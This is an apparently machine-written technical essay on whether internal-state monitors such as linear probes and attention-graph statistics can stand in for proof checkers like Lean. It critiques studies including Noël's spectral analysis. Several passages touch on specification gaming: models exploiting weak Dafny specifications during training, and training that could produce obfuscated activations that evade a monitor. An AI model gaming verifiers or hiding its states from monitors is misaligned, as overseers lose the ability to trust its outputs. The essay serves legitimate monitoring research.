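# Internal-state monitors as substitutes for formal proof checkers

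## What a proof checker guarantees and what an internal-state monitor measures

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a fixed logic. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, contains one. These programs can check only formal proofs, meaning proofs written in the checker's own language. Most mathematical proofs are informal, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and much other reasoning, such as a diagnosis, a legal argument or a forecast, has no formal version.

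Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now produce all of these kinds of reasoning, and people can check only some of it by hand. An internal-state monitor is a detector that judges a model's reasoning from the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. The proposal is to train a monitor on reasoning that can be verified with a proof checker or a known answer, then rely on it where neither exists. If that worked, a little extra computation would give something like a checker's verdict on reasoning that no checker can process. How closely the monitor must match a checker depends on what the checker's verdict guarantees.

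### How Lean checks a proof

Lean represents a proposition as a type and a proof of the proposition as a term of that type, so it checks a proof by checking the term's type. In ordinary programming, types are labels such as "whole number" or "text", and a compiler that checks types rejects a function that returns text if it was declared to return a whole number. In Lean, the declared type can be the proposition "b and a", and the only terms of that type are proofs that b and a both hold.

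Few people write these terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes a tactic as a program that modifies a proof state, an ordered list of goals that each come with the assumptions available for proving them. A tactic either fails or succeeds and leaves some number of new goals, possibly none. Here is a complete proof with three tactics:

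```
theorem flip_and (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line states the theorem that, given propositions a and b, a proof `ha` of a and a proof `hb` of b, b ∧ a holds, where ∧ means "and". The rule `And.intro` makes a proof of a conjunction out of a proof of each half, so `apply And.intro` replaces the initial goal, b ∧ a, with two goals, b and then a. `exact hb` closes the first and `exact ha` closes the second, which completes the proof. Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter, works through a similar but slightly longer proof and shows the goals that its first step creates. The current edition, Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, also prints the term that the tactics produce. For the theorem above, the term is `fun a b ha hb => ⟨hb, ha⟩`, a function that takes the propositions and their proofs and returns the two proofs as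 a pair.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages Lean goes through to check a script. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. Elaboration then translates the tree into Lean's core language, a much simpler type theory. During this stage, the tactics run and Lean fills in whatever the user left implicit. Elaboration also produces info trees, which record, among other things, the proof state at each point of the script. Finally, the kernel, a small type checker, checks that the finished term has the stated theorem as its type. In the example, `hb` proves b and `ha` proves a, so the pair ⟨`hb`, `ha`⟩ has type b ∧ a and the kernel accepts it.

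The typing rules of the core language are rules of inference, so any term that passes type checking is a derivation of the theorem from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. A tactic may run a long search, call a neural network or contain a bug, but it still has to produce a term that the kernel checks from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says that users don't need to trust the program that generated a proof, however complex it is, as long as they export the finished proof and check it separately. A rejection shows only that the script failed, which can happen even when the idea behind it is sound.

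A proof checker's guarantee has limits, partly because its kernel is software and can have bugs. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean checker written in Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug (one that would let the kernel accept an invalid proof) in the kernel during the whole release history of Lean 3, but some entered Lean 4 when its developers added features for speed. The paper proposes using several independent checkers, and versions in Rust and in Lean now exist. A proof can also depend on `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. It recommends a command that exposes the gap by listing every axiom a theorem rests on. The same page puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in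 its "malicious" category, together with code written to trick the user. For these it advises writing the theorem statement in a trusted file, building the proof in a sandbox, and replaying the result through more than one checker. A few assumptions remain even then, including that the statement in the trusted file means what its human author thinks it means.

### Labels for single steps

So far the verdict covers whole proofs. A monitor that has to find the place where an argument goes wrong needs labels at a finer grain, and elaboration produces these as a by-product, because Lean attaches each error to a position in the script. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned this record into training data. They split a proof Y into its tactics T₁, …, T_N and set g(Y) = 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. If j is the position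 of the first tactic with an error, tactic T_k receives the score

- 1, if g(Y) = 1;
- d₁, if g(Y) = 0 and k < j;
- d₂, if g(Y) = 0 and k ≥ j.

In the main experiment, d₁ was −0.05 and d₂ was −0.1. If someone swaps the last two lines of the proof above, `apply And.intro` still works, but `exact ha` now gives a proof of a for the goal b, and Lean reports an error there. The three tactics then score −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1.

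The third score comes from a rule that Kim and Yun added. Lean marks errors where it finds them, and their rule also counts everything after the first error as failed, because later steps build on an invalid prefix. The rule is sensible, and dropping it lowered the share of problems they solved in MiniF2F (a set of formally stated competition problems) from 59.2% to 58.2%, with 64 attempts per problem. But it changes what a label means, so a monitor trained on these scores learns to detect whether an error has occurred by a given step, rather than whether that step is itself wrong.

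Step labels added some information to the whole-proof verdict, though not a great deal, when Kim and Yun used them to train a 7-billion-parameter prover. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. With step scores in the reward, the share of MiniF2F problems solved in 64 attempts rose by 2.5 percentage points over the starting model, compared with 1.2 points when the reward used only the whole-proof verdict. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, both methods solved 19% of problems with the same number of attempts.

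The step labels don't show whether a tactic brings the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun call a tactic locally sound if it produces no error, meaning that Lean could carry it out under its rules. In an example from the tutorial chapter on tactics, the goal 2 + 3 = 5 has a one-word proof. The tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the number 3 with an arbitrary variable, and Lean accepts the step. The goal is now 2 + x = 5, which can't be proved because nothing is known about x. The step breaks no rule, since a proof of the general statement would also prove the special case. A monitor that reproduced Lean's step labels perfectly would therefore pass it.

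### Why informal reasoning cannot simply go to Lean

The obvious alternative to a monitor is to translate the informal reasoning into Lean and have the kernel check the proof. One problem is that the kernel checks whatever statement it receives, whether or not that statement matches the informal claim. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a Lean verification project, states that the result has value only insofar as the formal claim has the intended interpretation.

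In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) distinguish two conditions that a formal proof must meet before it can be used to verify an informal one. It must represent the theorem adequately and track the steps of the informal argument, and it can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Their example of failed tracking is a faulty proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. The proof assumes a largest prime N, multiplies all the numbers up to N together and adds one to get M. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", and M is larger than N, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem is true and can be proved in Lean, but the quoted step is wrong. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A formal proof of Euclid's theorem shows that the theorem holds but does not detect the error in this argument, so it does not establish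 whether a model's reasoning was sound.

As an example of failed representation, DeDeo and Duede cite an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical result about primes, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The steps followed the informal proof well enough, but no number satisfied the definition of "prime", so the theorem was true only because it applied to nothing. Deductive certainty begins only once the statement is fixed. Before then, formalizers guard against such errors by trying their definitions on test cases, and DeDeo and Duede point out that this yields inductive evidence, of the kind one has for a scientific claim.

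Getting the statement right is also slow. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to state one key intermediate theorem in Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a modern theorem of Peter Scholze. Formalization also makes proofs longer. DeDeo and Duede compare an informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which has seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and similar items, with its Lean version, which has at least 910 declarations.

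*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model can do the translating itself as it reasons. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and the tasks came from ProverQA, a collection of synthetic logic problems written as short stories about people. The model had to write out its reasoning in prose and then a full Lean proof, and reinforcement learning rewarded it most when the final answer was right and every step passed the prover. It earned that full reward on 13.77% of the hard problems and 4.35% of an extra set built to be harder still. The paper reports these figures as compile-and-verify rates, though they count an output only if its final answer is also right. The model answered 92.29% of the hard set and 83.15% of the extra set correctly, so about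 15% of its correct answers on the hard set came with a verified proof, and about 5% on the extra set.

The proofs that did compile were not much use either. Most shrank to a single call to `simp`, an all-purpose simplification tactic, and bore little resemblance to the prose above them, which is DeDeo and Duede's tracking failure again. (Chen and colleagues also write that accuracy and soundness fell below those of a model trained on final answers alone. Their own results table shows both falling on the extra set and rising on the hard one.)

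They had more success when the model wrote only a formal conclusion for each step, the rule used and the earlier steps it relied on, and a separate program did the proving. On the hard set, a second language model judged 76.07% of outputs to have both a right answer and valid reasoning, compared with 21.97% under training on final answers. They caution that the extracted formal statements may still not cover all of the prose. ProverQA also supplies a formal version of every problem, so the representation question hardly arose.

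A 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what larger systems can do. DeDeo and Duede mention that AI tools from Math, Inc. finished the Lean formalization of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem in February 2026, ahead of the people working on it. Writing Lean may well stop being the bottleneck. Someone would still have to judge whether the Lean code matches what the prose claimed, and much reasoning outside mathematics contains nothing that Lean code could match.

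### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This list is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The model also computes attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. The internal states that a monitor can use are the hidden states and the attention weights.

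The simplest trained monitor is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h, say the one at the last token of a proof step, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a single number. The sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimate of the probability that the step is valid. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

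If a hidden state has two entries, h = (0.2, 0.9), and a probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and p is about 0.27. If the step is labelled valid, y = 1. Training minimizes the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when p is far from y. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. With the multiple set to 1, w becomes roughly (2.15, −0.34), b becomes about 0.23, and p for the same hidden state rises to about 0.59. Training repeats this over thousands of labelled examples until w points along the direction in the hidden states that best separates valid steps from invalid ones.

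The direction a probe finds may reflect proof length, which could be enough for the probe to score above chance. Kim and Yun remark that longer Lean proofs are both slower to check and more prone to error, and they cut off each check after 15 seconds, so in data like theirs length alone predicts the label to some degree. A careful experiment therefore also reports a text baseline, a predictor that sees only the written output. If the probe does no better than the baseline, the experiment gives no evidence that internal states add anything.

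The usual measure of a monitor is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen correct case a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three valid steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invalid steps score 0.6 and 0.2. The valid step scores higher in five of the six valid–invalid pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

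AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same on new data even when a fixed threshold stops working. Halving all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a rule that accepts scores above 0.5 would then reject every step. AUROC also doesn't directly measure how errors add up over a proof with many steps. Lean's kernel has neither problem, because it applies no threshold and accepts a term with a thousand steps only if every step passes.

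### The substitution proposal taken apart

"Use a monitor where there is no proof checker" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

1. **Readability.** The internal states of a model carry information about whether its reasoning is valid, and a monitor can extract it. The test is AUROC on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data, compared with a text baseline.
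2. **Transfer.** A monitor fitted on one kind of data works on another kind without new labels. The researcher freezes w and b, applies them to the new material, and compares the verdicts with a truth obtained some other way.
3. **Survival under optimization pressure.** The monitor keeps working once people train a model to score well on it, or pick out the outputs with the best scores.

A probe could rank Lean steps almost perfectly but do no better than chance on prose if the direction it found reflects Lean's syntax. It could also transfer well to prose but fail when used as a reward.

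Models are now routinely trained against proof checkers. Training a model doesn't alter the kernel, the fixed program that examines the proof, but the model can learn to exploit gaps between the formal statement and the intention behind it. Tan saw this happen with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After he filtered out the faulty tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's feedback over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

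A probe has that weakness and two more. First, it makes mistakes even on the question it was built for, and selecting for high scores will favour outputs that it scores too high. Second, training changes the model's hidden states, which are the probe's input. This may produce obfuscated activations, internal states in which the monitor can no longer detect the property it learned to detect, even though the behaviour persists.

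How well these claims can be checked depends on the kind of reasoning. The kernel can check a formal proof on demand, so a monitor is hardly needed, except perhaps to abandon a hopeless attempt early. Formal proofs are still useful for testing monitors, because the kernel labels whole proofs and single steps exactly and with almost no effort. Informal proofs that someone could formalize can also be checked, but this takes a lot of work. A researcher can have experts grade or formalize a sample, measure how closely the monitor's scores agree with the results, and repeat this after the model has trained against the monitor.

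A substitute for a proof checker would be most useful for reasoning that has no formal counterpart, such as judging whether an experiment supports a conclusion or whether a plan has a flaw. Some of these questions are answered later, when a forecast comes due or a plan fails, and the answers can then serve as labels. For the rest, nobody could compute the monitor's AUROC, so a low one would go unnoticed. Trusting a monitor on those questions requires evidence of how it performed on related tasks with known answers, and some reason to think the new task resembles them in the features the probe relies on.

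## Attention patterns that separate valid from invalid Lean proofs

Lean proofs are a natural place to start collecting that evidence. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) is one of the closest published studies to the substitution proposal. Noël had seven language models read valid and invalid Lean proofs and looked for a difference in the models' attention weights. He then looked for one in informal solutions.

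Noël's monitor is a fixed statistic, not a trained probe. It turns the attention weights into a graph, computes a number from the graph and compares the number with a threshold. In a version of the work for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Noël offers the result as "soft assurances" for cases where Lean rejects a proof on technical grounds. The lay summary of *Geometry of Reason* for ICML, another machine-learning conference, goes further and claims that the method sometimes disagreed with proof checkers and was right on closer inspection.

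### From attention weights to a score

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own table of attention weights, A. Row i of the table shows how token i divides its attention between itself and the tokens before it, so every row adds up to 1. For a text of three tokens, one head's table might be:

```
        token 1   token 2   token 3
token 1   1.0       0         0
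token 2   0.2       0.8       0
token 3   0.2       0.6       0.2
```

Token 3 puts 0.6 of its attention on token 2 and 0.2 on token 1. Noël treats the tokens as the points of a graph and the attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. Attention has a direction and these links don't, so he averages the table with its mirror image:

W = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

He then averages W over the heads in the layer. With only one head, the example has a link of 0.3 between tokens 2 and 3, and links of 0.1 from token 1 to each of them.

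The next step is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D has the row sums of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, L is:

```
 0.2  -0.1  -0.1
-0.1   0.4  -0.3
-0.1  -0.3   0.4
```

Suppose v is a list of three numbers, one for each token. Multiplying L by v shows how far each token's number differs from those of its neighbours, with strong links counting for more. For a few special lists, the eigenvectors, the result is the same list multiplied by a constant, so that Lv = λv. The constant λ is the eigenvalue. The example has three:

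- (1, 1, 1) has λ = 0, because all the tokens have the same number.
- (2, −1, −1) has λ = 0.3. It sets token 1 apart from the others, across the weak links.
- (0, 1, −1) has λ = 0.7. It sets tokens 2 and 3 apart, across the strong link.

The eigenvalues act like frequencies. The higher the eigenvalue, the more sharply its corresponding pattern changes between strongly linked tokens.

The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.3, and it measures how well connected the graph is. If tokens 2 and 3 did not attend to token 1, the graph would split into two disconnected parts and the Fiedler value would be 0.

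The high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER, also uses the hidden states. Noël splits them into the patterns above, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes. The energy e_m is the squared size of the part that follows pattern m, added up over all the entries of the hidden state. For N tokens and a cutoff K in the middle of the list of patterns,

HFER = (e_{K+1} + … + e_N) / (e_1 + … + e_N).

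Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and the three tokens have the values 1, 3 and 2. The energies are then 12, 1.5 and 0.5. With K = 2, only the last pattern counts as high-frequency, so HFER is 0.5/14, or about 0.04. If the same values come in the order 2, 1, 3, the energies are 12, 0 and 2. HFER rises to about 0.14 because the two strongly linked tokens now differ more.

Noël also uses spectral entropy, which is high when the energy spreads over many patterns, and smoothness, which compares the variation across links with the most that the graph allows:

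smoothness = 1 − E / (λ_N‖X‖²), where E = Σ w_ij‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over pairs of tokens.

Here w_ij is the link between tokens i and j, x_i is the hidden state of token i, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and λ_N is the largest eigenvalue. The two orderings in the example have smoothness 0.92 and 0.86. E is a fifth statistic.

None of these formulas involves logic. Noël's hypothesis is that a model processes valid reasoning in a connected, orderly way, which would give a low HFER and a high Fiedler value. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, HFER at layer 30 averages 0.170 on the proofs he counts as valid and 0.333 on the others. A threshold between those averages gives a simple classifier.

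### The proofs and their changed labels

The data come from MiniF2F, the collection of formal competition problems that Kim and Yun also used. Noël started with 454 theorem–proof pairs. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones, which Lean had rejected. He monitored seven models from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral AI, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He gave them the finished proofs as input, so the statistics describe how a model processes an existing proof, whoever wrote it.

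Noël then relabelled between 33 and 51 rejected proofs as valid, depending on the model, and reports his main results on the new labels. He inspected by hand the rejected proofs that a model's spectral score classified as valid, and he reports that the score was frequently right. His example is the theorem that 2003 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, with the proof `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation. Lean timed out and rejected it, but Noël counts it as correct. He distinguishes "compiler validity" (acceptance by Lean) from "Platonic validity" (the logical coherence of the reasoning).

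Lean can reject a proof because of a timeout or a missing import even when the mathematics is sound, and a monitor that recognised such cases would be useful. But the relabelling can't show that this monitor does, because labels were selected for review using the monitor's own scores. A sound proof that Lean rejected would keep the label "invalid" if it had a bad spectral score, and would count as a success for the monitor.

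The new labels also differ between models. The relabeling added 51 valid proofs for Llama-3.2-1B and 33 for Qwen2.5-7B, from the same 454 texts. At least 18 proofs therefore count as valid when Noël evaluates the first model and as invalid when he evaluates the second, even though a proof's validity can't depend on which model is being evaluated.

In the `norm_num` example, the theorem is true, but the tactic didn't build a proof in the time allowed. Whether `norm_num` can prove a true statement depends on how `norm_num` works, and the one-word script contains no other reasoning to assess. If a true theorem and a plausible tactic are enough for Platonic validity, it's hard to say what would make a one-word proof of a true theorem invalid.

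A better test would remove the technical obstacle, for example by giving Lean more time or adding the missing import, then rerun the proof and relabel it only if the kernel accepts it. For proofs that need more repair, mathematicians could judge a random sample of all the rejected proofs without seeing the spectral scores. Either procedure would give one set of labels for all seven models.

### How well the statistics separate the proofs

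Noël measures separation with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, a d of 1.3 to 0.82 and a d of 3 to 0.98. His values on the relabelled proofs run from 2.09 to 3.30:

| Model | Strongest statistic | Cohen's d | Proofs relabelled as valid | Best calibrated accuracy | Nested cross-validation accuracy |
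|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value | 3.02 | 51 | 95.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER | 2.97 | 41 | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER | 3.00 | 39 | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy | 2.93 | 40 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER | 2.43 | 33 | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness | 3.30 | 51 | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness | 2.09 | 36 | 86.1% | 83.9% |

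For the calibrated figures, Noël chose the rule that worked best on the full set of proofs and reported its accuracy on the same set. Nested cross-validation is stricter. It divides the proofs into five parts and tests each part with the statistic, layer and threshold chosen on the other four. Its results, 82.8% to 85.9%, are the better guide to accuracy on new proofs of the same kind. A single split into training, validation and test proofs gave lower accuracies, 73.6% to 83.5%, though each was measured on only about 91 proofs.

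Noël attributes the gap between the two accuracy columns to calibration and denies that it reflects overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter, the threshold. But he also chose the statistic and the layer. Five statistics and 32 layers give 160 combinations in the larger models, and picking the best one on the test data will inflate any method's measured accuracy.

The relabelling may account for much of the gap too. Llama-3.2-1B's 95.6% means 434 correct verdicts out of 454. If the same rule picked out the 51 proofs that Noël relabelled, 51 of those verdicts were wrong under Lean's labels, and the accuracy falls to 84.4%, close to the 83.9% that nested cross-validation gives for this model. Noël doesn't say which labels the nested figures use. The choice also affects the baseline, since answering "invalid" every time scores 66% on the original labels and between 55% and 59%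 on the new ones.

The values reported for smoothness, the statistic behind the largest effect, also contradict its definition. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, because E is never negative and never exceeds λ_N‖X‖². Yet Noël reports averages for invalid proofs of −0.144 at one layer of Phi-3.5-mini and 1.012 at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Either the code computes something other than the published formula or numerical errors are distorting the result. The measured values may still separate valid from invalid proofs, but it's unclear what quantity they represent.

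Noël also writes that the effects have the same direction in all the models. HFER fits this description, since its average is lower for valid proofs wherever it ranks among a model's strongest statistics. Entropy does not, because in Llama-3.2-3B valid proofs have lower entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44).

Thresholds don't carry over between models either. When Noël applied Llama-3.1-8B's threshold to three other models, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. He estimates that a new model needs about 50 labelled proofs to set its threshold, so the lay summary's claim that the method works without labelled examples is wrong. Lean can easily supply those labels, but in a domain without a checker, someone has to get them another way.

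The classifier's accuracy varies little with proof length. On the new labels, its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B is 97.8% for proofs of fewer than 50 tokens and between 91.1% and 95.6% for longer ones. Noël takes this as evidence that the classifier doesn't use length as a stand-in for validity. He also suggests that the signal is stronger for complex reasoning, because the classifier was right on all the olympiad-level problems, but there were only 12.

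### Validity or authorship

In the original data, humans wrote all the valid proofs and language models wrote all the invalid ones. A detector that only recognised human writing would therefore score 100%. People and models format Lean differently, choose different tactics and write proofs of different lengths, so the attention patterns could reflect these differences rather than validity.

The relabelling puts some model-written proofs in the valid group, but authorship still predicts most of the labels. A perfect authorship detector would be wrong only about the relabelled proofs. It would score 92.7% on Qwen2.5-7B's labels and 92.1% on Mistral-7B's, compared with 89.9% and 86.1% for the spectral rules. On Llama-3.2-1B's labels it would score 88.8%, compared with 95.6% for the spectral rule. For the five models where the spectral rule scores higher, its advantage depends on counting as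 valid proofs that the method itself had nominated.

Noël recognises the confound and offers two controls. The first compares 16 model-written proofs that he considers valid with 16 that contain real errors. The Fiedler value at the final layer separates them with d = 1.30 (p = 0.002), but his other spectral statistics don't reach significance. The second control tests three simpler attention statistics, such as how sharply the weights concentrate on single tokens. These had separated the human proofs from the model proofs with d between 1.36 and 1.76, but their effect sizes fell to nearly zero on the 32 model-written proofs. He concludes that the simpler statistics had reflected authorship, and that about half of the spectral signal reflects logical structure.

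The near-zero results are good evidence that authorship alone can produce large effects in attention weights. The other half of the conclusion doesn't follow. All 16 "valid" proofs come from the relabelled set, so they were candidates only because their spectral scores already looked valid. Any spectral statistic that correlates with the one used to select them will tend to separate them from ordinary failures. The simpler statistics weren't used in the selection, so they had no such advantage.

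The control with corrupted human proofs avoids this circularity because its labels don't depend on the monitor. Noël made 40 damaged versions of valid human proofs by deleting steps or substituting the wrong lemma. In Llama-3.2-1B, average HFER at the final layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10), and the other three statistics also shifted significantly at both layers he tested. Since the valid and damaged proofs have the same author, this is the study's best evidence that the statistics respond to something besides who wrote the proof.

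Breaking a human proof, however, moves HFER only about 40% of the way from the valid average to the invalid average, which is 0.450 in the same model and layer. The edits also change more than the logic, since deleting a step shortens the text and a wrong lemma is an unexpected word in its context. Researchers could check whether HFER stays the same after harmless edits of the same size, such as removing a redundant step or replacing a lemma with an equivalent one.

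Predictability could also contribute to the main effect. MiniF2F has been public since 2021, so the monitored models' training data may include some of the human proofs, which would make those proofs predictable to the models whether or not the logic is sound.

The statistics are sensitive to wording in other settings too. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) reports that the Fiedler value in an early layer of Phi-3 averages 0.90 on active sentences and 0.14 on passive ones. The effect size is 8.42, compared with at most 3.30 for Noël's Lean proofs. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) uses three of the same statistics to describe how complexity and context length affect the way models process series of numbers. A difference in one of these statistics could therefore have many causes.

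As further evidence, Noël tested the mechanism by disabling induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When he disabled them in Llama-3.1-8B while the model read valid proofs, the Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10. He describes the rise as a loss of connectivity, but by his own definition a higher Fiedler value means a better-connected graph, and he lists a high value among the marks of a valid proof. Disabling the heads therefore moved the statistic towards the valid side. The experiment shows that induction heads influence the graph, but it doesn't connect them to validity.

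According to the lay summary, using the spectral score to choose among candidate proofs also raised success rates by up to 6.6%. That is a worthwhile gain if it holds up, but any score that ranks candidates somewhat better than chance can produce a gain, including one that mostly tracks how predictable the text is.

### From Lean to informal solutions

The experiment on informal mathematics is the most relevant to the substitution proposal. Noël ran Llama-3.2-1B on 227 prose solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, of which he counted 53 as valid and 174 as invalid. The largest effect size was 0.78, from the Fiedler value at layer 14, compared with 3.02 on Lean proofs with the same model. The best signals on Lean had been the Fiedler value at layer 0 and HFER at layers 0 to 11.

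On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, a threshold on the layer-14 Fiedler value classified 68.4% correctly, where guessing would score 50%. On the full set of 227 solutions, most of which are invalid, it classified 77.1% correctly. Always answering "invalid" would score 76.6%, a difference of one solution.

Noël also trained two standard classifiers on the spectral statistics. A random forest scored 74.5% and logistic regression 69.6%, both worse than giving every proof the same answer. He calls this "inverse overfitting" and takes it as a sign that the signal is simple and robust. It could equally mean there is little signal to learn. The single threshold beat the trained classifiers mainly because its predictions stayed close to that constant answer.

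The attention patterns probably carry some signal about validity. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so five statistics give 80 combinations to search, and the best of 80 will look good even on random data. The reported p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the two groups were really alike, is 0.00038. Multiplying by 80 to allow for the search gives about 0.03, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but not extremely unlikely. The effect size of 0.78 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.71. For comparison, *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* reports AUROCs of up to 0.77 on its own reasoning tasks, using only graphs of the written sentences and no internal states.

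Testing transfer from Lean would mean applying a rule fitted on Lean proofs, unchanged, to the informal solutions. For Llama-3.2-1B, Noël's best Lean rule accepts a proof if HFER at layer 11 is below 0.062 and the Fiedler value at layer 0 is above 0.443. The MATH result uses the statistic and layer that worked best on MATH. Noël calls the 68.4% "zero-shot", meaning without examples from the new task, but choosing layer 14 required knowing which MATH solutions were valid. Only the set of statistics to try carried over from Lean. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that validity can be read from attention patterns in informal text, and it barely tests transfer.

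To explain the change of statistic, Noël suggests that an error in Lean breaks a rigid syntax and shows up as local roughness, which HFER detects. He suggests that an error in prose leaves the grammar intact but disconnects the argument from its premises, and that the Fiedler value detects the missing connection. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing which statistic did best. Testing it as a prediction would require a new set of informal solutions, with the layer and threshold fixed in advance. Noël acknowledges in his list of limitations that generalization to informal mathematics "remains to be established".

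When the new domain has labels, the user can choose the statistic, layer and threshold again without harm. In a domain where outputs can't be checked, the user would have to guess all three, as well as the direction of the effect. Noël lists high spectral entropy as a mark of valid Lean proofs, but *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which applies the same statistics to models that call outside software tools, finds higher entropy when the model hallucinates. A monitor that used Noël's entropy rule there would tend to approve the hallucinated calls and flag the correct ones.

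## Probes trained on final answers and the search for the failing step

Noël needed labelled proofs to choose a statistic, a layer and a threshold, and training a probe takes many more. In informal mathematics, labels are easiest to get from problems with a known final answer. Researchers can have a model solve thousands of such problems, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the mark from the model's hidden states. These probes separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But a substitute for a proof checker would have to detect bad reasoning, and a wrong answer is only an indirect sign of that.

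### Recognising a correct answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They often reach an answer and then try another approach, so one trace can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these to get several labelled examples from each trace. They split the trace at blank lines and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the true one. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

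Suppose a model solving 2x + 6 = 10 first writes x = 8, then "wait", and then finds x = 2. The first chunk is labeled 0 because its answer is wrong, and the second is labeled 1 because its answer is right. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk. Zhang and colleagues allowed the probe one hidden layer of its own, but in 15 of their 24 model-dataset combinations they selected a version without one, which is an ordinary linear probe.

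The six models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the datasets are mathematical: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AIME (harder competition problems). The fourth, KnowLogic, consists of multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives the AUROC for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, when the probe trains on one dataset and is then applied to another:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
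|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained and tested on AIME scored 0.80. Zhang and colleagues write that all their probes score above 0.7 on the dataset they were trained on, but this model's KnowLogic probe doesn't.

The probe ranks answers almost as well when it is moved between GSM8K and MATH, but it falls nearly to chance when moved from school problems to logic. Oddly, the probe trained on logic ranks mathematical answers better than logical ones, though its 0.81 on AIME comes from only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes don't transfer reliably from logic to mathematics, and the probabilities support this conclusion better than the rankings do. On the three mathematical datasets, the logic probe's probabilities were off by 17 to 31 percentage points on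 average, compared with 3 to 10 for probes trained on the dataset they were tested on. A user who set a threshold on logic questions would therefore accept the wrong share of mathematical answers, much as Noël's thresholds failed on new models.

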